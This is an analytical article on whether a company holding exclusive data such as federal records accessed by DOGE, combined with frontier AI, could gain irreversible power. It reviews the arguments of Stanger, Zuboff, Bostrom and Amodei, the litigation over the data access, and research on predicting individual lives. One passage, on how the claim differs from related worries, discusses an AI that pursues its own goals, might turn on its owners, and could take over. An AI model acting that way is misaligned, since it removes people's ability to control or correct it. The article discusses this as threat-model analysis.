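# Data, frontier AI and economic forecasting in one company's hands as a route to catastrophe

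## What is the claimed danger, and who has argued for it?

Some writers on technology and politics argue that a private company could gain dangerous power through prediction. The company would hold large datasets that nobody else has and analyse them with some of the most capable AI. It could then forecast the economy, spot weaknesses in governments and model voters so much better than anyone else that the rest of society could no longer keep it in check. The claim draws on an older debate about firms that profit from personal data, and on a separate one about who would control very advanced AI.

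Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, made the most specific version of this argument in *DOGE threat*, a March 2025 essay on the news site The Conversation. The essay concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk headed in the second Trump administration while also controlling the AI company xAI. DOGE had gained access to at least seven sensitive federal databases, including those of the tax and social security agencies. Stanger feared that the records would be used to train xAI's models, but the White House press secretary denied that this was happening.

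The records are administrative data, such as the tax, benefit and health-claim files a government keeps to run its programmes. Stanger rates them far above the web text on which AI companies mostly rely, because they cover whole populations, including people who never use social media or shop online. They also follow the same people for years, so an analyst can connect a decision with its later consequences. They are comparatively reliable because agencies record them in standard formats, audit them and have to meet legal requirements for accuracy. Medicare claims, for example, show which treatments patients received and what happened to them afterwards, rather than what people say online about a health policy.

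Stanger then imagines a company training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, on all this data. She calls Treasury data "perhaps the most valuable prize" because they include real-time federal payments, complete tax records and payments to contractors. She argues that a company could use them to develop "extraordinary capabilities for economic forecasting and market prediction", spot economic weaknesses before they became crises, and invest accordingly. With health records, it could sell insights to drug companies and insurers, and influence health policy because its predictions were better than anyone else's. With records of grants, inspections and emergency responses, it could build management systems that city governments would come to depend on, "effectively privatizing aspects of urban governance".

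Stanger ends her essay by saying that AI systems drawing on government data could influence electoral outcomes, but she gives this one sentence and no mechanism. She also offers no test of a model trained on such records, so the essay is best read as a hypothesis about what the data would make possible. In *Efficiency − or empire?*, another essay from early 2025, she puts the same hypothesis more briefly, writing that feeding the federal data into xAI's chatbot Grok would make it better than any other system at "predicting economic shifts, identifying government vulnerabilities and modeling voter behavior". Her historical parallel in that essay is the British East India Company, which began in 1600 with exclusive trading rights, gained the right to mint currency in 1677 and ended up ruling most of what is now India.

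### Earlier versions of the idea

Shoshana Zuboff had already described prediction as a product, under the name "surveillance capitalism". In her account (Zuboff 2020), companies record what people do, use some of the data to improve their services, and turn the rest into forecasts of behaviour that they sell to other businesses. Her first example of a worldwide success is Google's click-through rate, which advertisers use to judge how likely people are to click on an advertisement. She argues that competition then drove firms to collect more data and more kinds of data, including a jogger's pace or someone's search for a parking space. Eventually, she says, they discovered that the most predictive data come from nudging people towards the behaviour the firm has forecast.

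This last step treats prediction, influence and power as one thing, though the rest of the argument has to keep them separate. A company might correctly predict that a voter will stay at home without knowing how to get that voter to the polls. Even if it could do both, a court or a parliament might still be able to take away any power it had. Zuboff does connect prediction with power. The definition of surveillance capitalism in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) includes concentrations of wealth, knowledge and power "unprecedented in human history". But the companies she describes get rich by selling forecasts to many customers, whereas the company Stanger describes is dangerous largely because it alone has the data. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier touched on a similar possibility in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication. He saw no evil scheme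 in Silicon Valley, and said that Google had not set out to collect everybody's data so that it could "manipulate outcomes" by statistical means.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forecasting is a small part of his account. He lists six abilities that would matter strategically in a machine far more intelligent than people, and places forecasting under strategic planning and psychological modelling under the manipulation of people. Economic productivity is a separate ability, useful because wealth buys influence. He mentions in passing that such a machine might gain power by manipulating financial markets or hijacking political processes, but suspects this would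 be slower than building its own infrastructure.

Most of Bostrom's argument concerns the size of the lead. He looked at six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the fission bomb and the first satellite launches, and put the gap between the leading power and its nearest follower at between one and 60 months. Whether such a gap matters depends on how fast the technology is moving. Suppose an AI project needs nine months to get from human-level ability to the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, and three more months to get far beyond human intelligence. The leading project finishes in month 12. A rival that starts six months later doesn't reach the point of self-driven improvement until month 15, so on these assumptions a six-month lead is decisive. The calculation doesn't depend on exclusive data. A later essay, *Could one country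 outgrow the rest of the world*, explores an economic route to the same position, in which the country that leads in AI grows faster than everyone else without attacking anyone.

More recently Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has named AI companies as a danger. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked the actors who might misuse AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and then AI companies. He included the companies because they control datacentres and frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He wrote that they mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". The following month Fortune (2026) reported his remark on a podcast that power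 had become concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident". Amodei's conclusion is closer to Stanger's than the mechanism he describes is, since he says little about private datasets or economic forecasts.

### The argument in five premises

Stanger does not number her steps. Put in order, the argument needs five:

1. One company gets data that others lack.
2. The data and a frontier model together predict society much better than existing methods do.
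3. Better prediction gives the company an edge over markets, governments and voters.
4. The company turns that edge into wealth and political power.
5. Others cannot reverse that power.

All five premises have to hold, and each matters only if the earlier ones do. The probability that they all hold is therefore the probability of premise 1, times the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, all five would hold about a third of the time. This calculation covers only this route to power, and Bostrom's and Amodei's arguments could succeed even if premise 1 failed.

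Premise 1 requires a company to have data that its rivals can't match, not just a lot of data. It would be false if governments kept their records to themselves or opened them to every developer on the same terms, or if rivals could buy or collect data nearly as good.

The second premise fails if the extra records add little to what prices, surveys and published statistics already reveal, or if the events that matter most have no precedent in the records. It also fails if most of the improvement comes from the model, because any firm with a comparable model could then get most of the benefit without the exclusive data. Stanger expects a model to learn "the actual relationships between policies and outcomes", which means it must predict what a change in policy would cause. Records of past payments show what happened to the people who received them, but they don't directly show what would have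 happened to those people without the money.

Premise 3 depends on the forecasting edge, the amount by which one actor's forecasts are more accurate than those of rivals and markets. A company that predicts next month's inflation to within a tenth of a percentage point has no edge if bond traders do equally well. The premise also combines three different contests, with markets, governments and voters, and the company could win one and lose the others. It would have no edge over markets if competing traders improved at the same pace, or over a government whose agencies could run the same analysis on the same records. An accurate forecast of someone's vote may not give the company a way to change it.

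Premise 4 would be false if forecasts turned out to be worth less than they seem, or if the money they earned bought little political influence. A city that depended on one company's software might find another supplier. Even in fiction, trading is not clearly the best route. In Max Tegmark's *The Last Invention of Man*, a 2017 story about a company research team that takes over the world with a secret AI, the researchers first consider the stock market, then decide that selling products will earn far more.

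Premise 5 would make the risk catastrophic. A catastrophic risk is the chance of very severe harm to whole societies, especially harm that they cannot undo. The harm here is extreme power concentration, in which a very small group holds power that the rest of society cannot check or take back. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that seizing a single institution, even a powerful government, would not yet qualify, because no institution today makes all the important decisions.

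The premise is false if legislatures, courts, competitors or the public can still tax the company, break it up, copy its methods or seize its assets. The East India Company lost its rule over India to the British Crown in 1858. Bostrom himself thought that a leading project might be especially exposed to expropriation and anti-monopoly action. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of his book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it significantly more likely that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. On copying, Bostrom answers that it may get harder as the gap widens, and he compares the follower to a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back to be sheltered from the wind by the riders in front. Christiano accepted that a very fast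 jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.

### How the claim differs from related worries

An ordinary monopolist can overcharge customers and keep rivals out of its market, but the state can still regulate it or break it up. Under premise 5, the state could no longer do this to the company in the argument. That company need not be a monopolist, since a firm with a small share of every market could still have the best forecasts in each. One indication of how far today's companies are from the one in the argument is that none earns as much as 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours.

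Privacy is a separate concern too, although the same databases raise both. Privacy law mostly protects identifiable people, and Stanger argues that removing names would not help, because the predictive value lies in patterns across millions of records. A company could respect every individual's confidentiality and still learn how a region would react to a benefit cut. The security technologist Bruce Schneier warned Congress about the same federal data in June 2025. In *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*, Schneier (2025) said that "data is power" and that DOGE had weakened security and merged separate databases into an attractive target for adversaries. He was describing harm from outsiders breaking in, whereas Stanger is concerned with deliberate use by the company that already has the data.

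The AI in this argument does what its owners want. Much of the literature on advanced AI concerns the opposite case, in which a system pursues its own goals against the people who built it. Bostrom thought that whoever controlled the first superintelligent machine would probably have a decisive advantage, but that the machine itself would hold power more directly and might turn on its owners as well as on everyone else. 80,000 Hours treats a takeover by AI as a separate problem from a takeover by people using AI, but notes that some of the same developments could enable either one. The risk of an AI takeover could also make a human one less likely, because people who suspected that their AI might turn on them would have a reason not to use it to seize power.

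## What data could one AI company hold?

The first premise, that one company gets data others lack, is based on a real episode. On 20 January 2025, President Trump created DOGE and told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records". DOGE teams then sought data from the tax agency, the Social Security Administration (SSA) and the agency that runs Medicare, according to *Trump is enabling Musk and DOGE to flout conflicts of interest*, a report from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute. At some agencies they could only read files, and at others the courts were still deciding what they could see. By late 2026 auditors and judges had confirmed much of the access but had established far less about where the data went.

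### What DOGE reached

The data DOGE reached included the payment records that Stanger valued most. Between 20 January and 11 April 2025, the DOGE team at the Treasury had broad access to three systems that certify federal payments, process them and keep the accounts, according to *DOGE* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Treasury had not fully implemented its own security and privacy controls, and one DOGE member failed to secure some information properly. The government-technology news site FedScoop reported that nobody told one departing DOGE staff member about the duty to protect data after leaving. The underlying audit, GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), covers only those twelve weeks, and GAO is still examining what happened at the Treasury afterwards.

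GAO also looked at six other agencies. Four of them, including the regulators of securities markets and consumer finance, reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems for contracts, grants, personnel and finances, but gave GAO too little information to determine the extent of that access. The other two, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, did not answer GAO's questions about which systems DOGE could use. The total is well above the seven databases in Stanger's essay, but the higher count alone doesn't strengthen her case, because a system for managing contracts doesn't hold records on the whole population.

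Daniel Berulis, an IT employee at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, claimed that DOGE had gained access to sensitive data there in a way that might have caused a serious breach (PBS News, *NLRB whistleblower claims Musk's DOGE potentially caused significant security breach*, 2025). GAO later found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered the personnel systems they had asked to access. But GAO's finding only covers the period from 16 April 2025, the day PBS published its interview with Berulis, so it doesn't show what happened before then.

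In the clearest legal finding, Judge Denise Cote ruled on 20 October 2026 that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, had unlawfully given DOGE access to personnel records. OPM had opened records on tens of millions of past, present and would-be federal workers to about twenty DOGE agents. The government said DOGE was modernising old systems, but Cote found no explanation of why that work required personal details when earlier modernisation had not, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). She has not yet chosen a remedy, and the workers want her to order that any extracted data be deleted.

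*Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) reports that many DOGE agents have since left the government and that OPM has withdrawn their access. Trujillo is a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the workers. But withdrawing access does not retrieve any copy already made, and deleting a copy would not change a model already trained on it.

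### The Social Security records

The Social Security Administration holds information on nearly everyone in the United States, including bank account numbers, citizenship status, tax information and, for people who claim disability benefits, detailed medical histories. In February 2025 two unions and a retirees' group sued to stop DOGE from accessing this information. The trial judge, Ellen Hollander, issued a temporary order in March and a longer-lasting injunction in April. The injunction still let DOGE staff see anonymised data if they had completed the usual training and background checks, and particular named records if they also explained in writing why they needed them.

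The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on 6 June 2025 in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees*, allowing SSA's DOGE team to see the records "in order for those members to do their work". The majority did not decide whether the access was lawful. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, pointed out that SSA's fraud reviews normally start with anonymised data and move to named records only where something looks suspicious.

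In April 2026 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, cancelled the injunction. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) explained that the plaintiffs had not shown, on the evidence available when Hollander issued the injunction, that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. But the decision, *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), allowed the lawsuit to continue. A majority held that unauthorised access can be a real injury even if nobody misuses the data, comparing it to a psychiatrist handing a patient's private journal to the office janitor.

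Other cases have had mixed results. The appeals court also threw out an injunction that a separate group of unions and veterans had won, and that decision took effect in May 2026, according to Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions’ DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026). A judge in Washington has let a proposed class action over federal employees' data go ahead, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

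The most detailed admissions came from the government's own lawyers. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected several things it had told Hollander. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Swift (2026), in *AFSCME v. SSA*, forwarded the corrections to the appeals court. The department now said that:

- DOGE staff at SSA had shared data for about ten days in March 2025 through Cloudflare, an outside company's servers that SSA had not approved for its data. SSA could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still there.
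- One of them had emailed the Department of Homeland Security an encrypted file, which SSA believes held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, and had copied in a senior DOGE adviser. SSA could not open the file, and did not know whether the adviser had the password.
- One had searched SSA's master file of Social Security numbers on the morning of 24 March, four days after Hollander's temporary order.
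- One had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. SSA had seen no evidence that the group received its data.

In July 2026 two Democratic senators complained that SSA still had not determined what was in the file or what had gone to Cloudflare, according to FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026). Hollander has let the plaintiffs collect evidence on whether DOGE defied her orders, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

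Two whistleblower complaints go further than the admissions. In 2025 SSA's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE members had put a copy of the master file, Numident, on a cloud server without the required security monitoring. The file includes names, dates of birth, addresses, citizenship status and parents' names. SSA denied the claim, and Borges left soon afterwards in what he called an involuntary resignation, according to an account on Rep. Larson's website. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*, a newsletter from a group that sues for government records, states that the January filing "seemingly confirmed" the allegation. That overstates the filing, in which the Justice Department admitted to the use of Cloudflare and to searches of Numident but did not mention a cloud copy of the whole file.

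The second complaint is closer to what Stanger fears. According to American Oversight, a former DOGE software engineer allegedly told colleagues that he had downloaded Numident and a file of death records onto a thumb drive to use at his new private employer. If true, that would be a transfer to a company. American Oversight does not name the employer, and the allegation is one person's account of what another person said.

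### Did any of it reach xAI?

These rulings, audits and admissions neither prove nor rule out a transfer of data to xAI. The Justice Department's corrections do not mention the company, and Cote's ruling concerned what DOGE staff could see inside the government. The Social Security lawsuit began with the claim that the access itself was illegal, not that DOGE had passed the data on, so the early hearings were not designed to determine whether it had.

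The White House denial covered only the training of Musk's models. A company could profit from records without training a model on them, for instance by having a finished model analyse them or by running ordinary statistics on them. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that DOGE was using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data, but Reuters could not establish which data had been entered into it.

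Stanger had two pieces of evidence for her suspicion. One was that SpaceX employees had email addresses at the Federal Aviation Administration, which shows that they had an opportunity to transfer data but not that they did. The other was that Grok did not clearly deny having used government data, which is very weak evidence because a chatbot can't reliably inspect its own training data. The staffing link became more direct in 2026, when xAI merged into SpaceX, because a SpaceX employee who had kept federal records would now work for the company that develops Grok.

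Reid went further in *Musk’s DOGE and the Data Rush*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and suggested that Musk wanted exclusive access to the archives of US surveillance agencies. He reasoned that AI developers were running out of human-written text, and that the archives held petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of private conversation, including slang and dialects that rarely appear in published writing. He labelled the post speculative and said in a footnote that its central idea should be treated as fiction.

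There are reasons to doubt this speculation. Trump's order covered unclassified records, but surveillance archives are largely classified. Size alone would not make the archives unusual, since Common Crawl, a free public collection of web pages, also runs to petabytes. And more text for training a chatbot is different from the payment and benefit histories that Stanger thinks would help forecast the economy.

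### What secrecy law covers

The Privacy Act of 1974 was the main law at issue in the OPM and Social Security cases. It forbids federal agencies to disclose records about a person without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. DOGE relied on the exception for agency employees who "have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". Cote found that OPM had violated the Act's limit on disclosure between agencies and its requirement to keep records secure. Formally, the workers won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. The Privacy Act gives judges little power to order an agency to stop sharing data.

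The Act leaves a large gap in protection against the danger Stanger describes. It protects records that an agency looks up by a person's name or number, and it binds the agency but not a company that ends up with the records. It mostly wouldn't cover a file with every identity properly removed, though Stanger thinks such a file would be enough to create the danger. An official who knowingly discloses protected records commits only a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $5,000.

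Tax secrecy is stricter. Section 6103 of the tax code bars officials and contractors from disclosing tax returns, or information drawn from them, unless the code specifically allows it. A wilful breach is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. But the definition of protected information excludes data that cannot be linked, directly or indirectly, to a particular taxpayer, so anonymised tax data raises the same problem.

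Data collected for official statistics has the tightest rules, at least on paper. The Census Bureau may use people's answers only to produce statistics, and staff who reveal them face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. A 2002 law extended similar protection to survey answers that other agencies collect under a promise of confidentiality. Because these laws limit how the answers can be used as well as whether they can be disclosed, commercial use is much harder to justify.

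A separate government directive restricts who may see major economic figures before publication. Someone who saw the monthly jobs report a day early could profit from it without any AI. Federal ethics rules also forbid officials from trading on nonpublic government information or using it to further a private interest. The Economic Policy Institute found no evidence that Musk had filed the required ethics forms. It also noted that a senior DOGE staffer at the housing department was on leave from a property-technology company.

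### What companies collect for themselves

A company could hold a lot of personal data without access to any government database. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. It may train models on conversations from personal accounts unless users opt out, but by default it doesn't train on business customers' data. People use chatbots to discuss things they haven't done yet, such as leaving a job or buying a house, while tax and benefit files usually record such decisions only afterwards.

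Google reported in March 2025 that it handles more than five trillion searches a year. It has said since 2017 that it does not scan Gmail messages to choose advertisements. For accounts opened since 2020, it deletes search activity after 18 months by default, and it has moved its record of users' past locations from its own servers to their phones. Both changes show that a company may decide not to keep data it could collect.

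Meta counted about 3.5 billion daily users across its apps in September 2025. That December it began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see, though not at first in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages from end to end, so Meta cannot read them.

Musk's companies are the clearest example of an attempt to keep data exclusive. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and X's terms let it train AI on users' posts unless they opt out. In June 2025 X barred outside developers from using its content to train frontier models. The ban protects new posts better than old ones, because it does not erase the collections of older posts others already made.

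Payment data is spread across more companies. Visa processed about 234 billion transactions in the year to September 2024, and it records the merchant, the amount and the time, though usually not the items. Mastercard, the banks and large retailers each hold some of the data too. The payroll company ADP has wage records for more than 26 million American workers and uses its records to publish employment estimates.

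A company without such customers can buy data. Brokers combine data on people's income, location and spending, then sort those people into groups such as "affluent baby boomer" for advertisers. The Economic Policy Institute cites an estimate that the global data-broker market was worth about $434 billion in 2025. It adds that if DOGE's access gave Musk a tenth of the insight that brokers sell, the data would be worth $43.4 billion. The tenth is an assumption, so the figure only illustrates the scale. The broker market also weakens the first premise, because a company's rivals can usually buy the same data.

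Personal agents could bring these separate records together. People who use OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse can connect their email and shopping accounts, and an inbox contains receipts, bills, travel bookings and job offers from hundreds of organisations. No card network or retailer sees all of that for one person. The agent's developer faces limits on how it can use this data. Google, for example, forbids apps that connect to Gmail through its official interface from training general-purpose AI models on what they read there, although it can change that policy.

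For most types of data, some rival holds a partial substitute. Federal records are the hardest to match, and US law restricts them more tightly than most of the data that companies collect.

| Data | Main holder | Who has something similar | How fresh | Main US legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns | Internal Revenue Service | State tax agencies, tax-software and payroll companies | Mostly yearly | Section 6103; separate limits on tax preparers |
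| Federal payments | Treasury | Paying agencies; banks see part | Daily | Privacy Act for records about individuals |
| Social Security records | SSA | Credit bureaus and employers, in part | Benefits monthly, earnings yearly | Privacy Act; section 6103 for tax information |
| Medicare claims | Medicare agency | Insurers, hospitals, approved researchers | Weeks to months | Privacy Act; health-privacy rules |
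| Census and survey answers | Statistical agencies | Polling and market-research firms, on a smaller scale | Monthly to every ten years | Statistical use only |
| Chatbot conversations | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, SpaceX | Each other | Immediate | Company terms; state privacy laws |
| Searches | Google | Microsoft; AI companies, increasingly | Immediate | Company terms; state privacy laws |
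| Social posts | Meta, SpaceX (through X) | Other platforms; anyone who can collect public posts | Immediate | Platform terms; copyright |
| Card payments | Visa, Mastercard, banks | Retailers, payment apps, data brokers | Seconds to days | Financial-privacy law |
| Phone location | Mobile carriers, app companies | Data brokers | Minutes to days | Telecoms law for carriers; state privacy laws |
| Connected email and shopping accounts | Email providers and retailers; agent developers with the user's permission | Rival agent developers | Immediate | Communications-privacy law; terms of the connected service |

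## Does more data make people and economies more predictable?

If a company did get exclusive records, the argument would still depend on its second premise, that those records and a frontier model together would predict society much better than existing methods do. Researchers have tried something close to this in Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which let approved researchers analyse records on the whole population. Their results support the premise somewhat, but much less than Stanger's essay suggests.

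### Three ways to use the records

The most ambitious option is to train a new model on the records. Researchers write each life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a pay rise or a move. They then train the model to fill in missing events or predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. The model can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. But it learns only from the records, so it can't account for a new law or a war, and it needs records of a very large number of lives.

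Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on the records, which the company first has to convert from rows of codes into text. Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, proposed converting whole life histories this way, and *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) applied a similar method to house moves. An existing language model has already learned rough patterns, such as what usually follows an apprenticeship, so it needs fewer records than one trained from scratch.

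Fine-tuning can also take little computing power. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on one processor in about five days. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. However, the company can't easily tell which of a fine-tuned model's answers come from the records and which come from web text, and the model can't reliably count cases.

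A company could also leave the records in a database and let AI agents write queries and run statistics on them, as DOGE reportedly did with Grok. The agents can count cases exactly, use that morning's data and build ordinary statistical models. But they find only the patterns they test for, and the company can no longer use them this way if it loses access to the database. A model already trained on the records would still work, though it would slowly go out of date.

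None of these methods can recover a fact that nobody recorded and that left no trace in anything else they did record.

### Why the amount soon matters less than the kind

An invented example shows why. Suppose an analyst wants to predict people's income next year, on a scale where guessing the average for everybody gives an average squared error of 1. With *n* records, the analyst's error is:

error = 0.75 + 5/√*n*

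The error is 0.80 with 10,000 records, 0.755 with a million, and 0.7505 with 100 million. The first hundredfold increase reduces the error by 0.045, and the second by only 0.0045. Adding more records can't bring the error below 0.75, because that part comes from luck and from things the records leave out.

Now suppose the analyst also learns whether each person plans to change jobs, and this lowers the error floor to 0.60. With just 10,000 of these fuller records, the error is 0.65, lower than the analyst could get with any number of the old records.

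Researchers often report R², which on this scale is 1 minus the error. It is 0 for someone who guesses the average every time and 1 for someone who is always exactly right. In the example, expanding the original dataset from 10,000 records to 100 million raises R² from 0.20 to just under 0.25, while asking the extra question raises it to 0.35 without adding any people.

### Tests on real lives

The first big test, the Fragile Families Challenge, had few people and a great many variables. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on this competition, which used a long-running survey of American children born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them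 for the rest. These outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had been laid off.

The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well. The teams used very different techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so a better technique alone would probably not have made the predictions accurate.

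Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested whether the organisers had just picked six hard outcomes. They predicted 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01. The outcomes they could predict mostly change slowly or follow a known course, such as household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62). Even for height, a model that used only the child's sex and height ranking at age nine did as well as the best model. But the study covered 2,121 families, so it can't show whether data on millions of families would have improved the predictions.

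In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023), a Danish team trained a model called life2vec on day-by-day records of the health, work, income and addresses of about six million people from 2008 to 2015. They used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, 11% above the other methods they tried. It could also predict, to some extent, how people would answer questions about their personality. A simpler network could also do some of this, and the team credited much of life2vec's versatility to the dataset.

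Savcisens and colleagues contrasted this with the Fragile Families Challenge and argued that very detailed data made accurate predictions about individuals possible. But early death and eviction are different outcomes, and the studies covered different countries, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in accuracy came from having more people, better variables or an easier question.

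A Dutch competition came much closer to separating them and is the best evidence so far on Stanger's premise. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, asked 147 researchers to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All could use a detailed survey with known outcomes for 987 people. A smaller group also got government registers on about four million people, covering taxes, jobs, education, benefits, housing and family ties, mostly going back to the mid-1990s.

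The organisers scored the entries with F1, which rises when a model finds more of the people who had a child and falls when it raises more false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The best model using the registers scored 0.59, and the best model using the survey scored 0.76. Part of the gap arose because births were more common in the survey sample. When the organisers corrected for this in two different ways, the survey model scored 0.68 and 0.63. It also made smaller errors than the register model when they tested both on the same people. The best register model found 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of the people it predicted would have a child did not.

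The survey did so well mainly because it asked people whether and when they wanted a child. A model using only those answers scored 0.64. The size of the registers helped at first. When the organisers trained the best register model on about as few people as the survey had, it scored 0.50. Most of the improvement came with the first 100,000 people, and the millions after that added very little.

Luck explains only part of the shortfall. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chances of conceiving, miscarrying and becoming pregnant by accident, and estimated that a forecaster who knew everything else could score between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register data. Better information could therefore raise scores a lot. The organisers had left out medical treatments and prescriptions, which are among the records Stanger worries about.

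Stanger also expects that government records combined with real-time private data would "far exceed what any current system can achieve". The Dutch team tried a simple combination, feeding the register model's predictions into the survey model, and the score rose modestly, from 0.63 to 0.68.

People tell chatbots about their plans before any government file records them. If plans predict other decisions as well as they predict births, AI companies may learn more from their own users than they would from federal records. A weakness of chat logs is that users mention only what they want help with, whereas the Dutch survey asked everyone the same question.

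In medicine, too, one good variable can predict better than a long history. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the health histories of about 400,000 people in Britain to estimate the risk of more than 1,000 diseases. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test did. Given two people of the same age and sex, one of whom was about to get a disease, the model typically gave that person the higher risk about 76% of the time, falling to 70% for diagnoses ten years ahead.

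When the model simulated people's health after the age of 60, it got about 17% of the diagnoses right in the first year, compared with 12 to 13% for predictions based on age and sex alone.

### Does a stronger model help?

In the Dutch competition, a stronger model didn't help. One team adapted life2vec to the registers and another fine-tuned a large language model on them, and both scored 0.57. The winning entry scored 0.59 using decision trees, a standard method that needs no frontier model.

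The strongest case for language models comes from a German study. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model with 24 billion parameters on the lives of about 65,000 people, then used it to predict each person's next life event and their age when it happened. The model got both right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best alternative. Most of the gain was in timing, since the model's lead on the type of event alone was only 61.6% to 58.2%. A model with the same general design as life2vec, trained from scratch on the same people, got both right 8.8% of the time.

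A pretrained model seems to help most where records are scarce. This is evidence against the idea that a company needs exclusive data on a whole population, because a rival with a good language model and a research survey could get some of the same benefit.

Binz and colleagues found something similar in psychology. They fine-tuned their model, Centaur, on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. In all but one of the experiments they compared, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialist psychological models did.

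Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, then trained fourteen much smaller models on the same data. On familiar experiments, one with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion. Each time they doubled the data, their largest model's error fell by less, first by 0.016, then by 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. The larger models were clearly better only on new kinds of experiment. If that holds outside the laboratory, a frontier model would be most useful in situations without close precedents, such as a pandemic or a financial panic, but these are very different from a psychology experiment with unfamiliar rules.

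### The Bridgewater result

In June 2026 Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, reported that the right private data could help a weaker model beat a stronger one. It had worked with Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, to fine-tune Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model. They trained it on six routine tasks, such as deciding whether a news article would interest an investor who follows whole economies. According to the companies' own account, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the model's answers matched those of Bridgewater's investors 84.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the best commercial model they tried. The fine-tuned model also cost about a fourteenth as much per task. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies the commercial model as OpenAI's GPT 5.5.

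The commercial models scored about 50% when the companies gave them a simple description of each task, and their scores rose to the mid-70s after investors rewrote the instructions. The investors couldn't put the rest of their judgment into words, but they could label examples.

The improvement came from those labels. The companies first trained a model on labels bought from non-experts, and it did badly because many of the labels were wrong. They then sent Bridgewater's experts only the examples on which the model and the labellers disagreed, and trained on the corrected set.

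This supports Stanger's belief that exclusive data can be worth a lot, but it lends less support to her conclusion, because Bridgewater didn't need a frontier model of its own. Any firm with good experts could download the same model and train it on their judgment, which would spread the advantage across many firms instead of concentrating it in one AI company.

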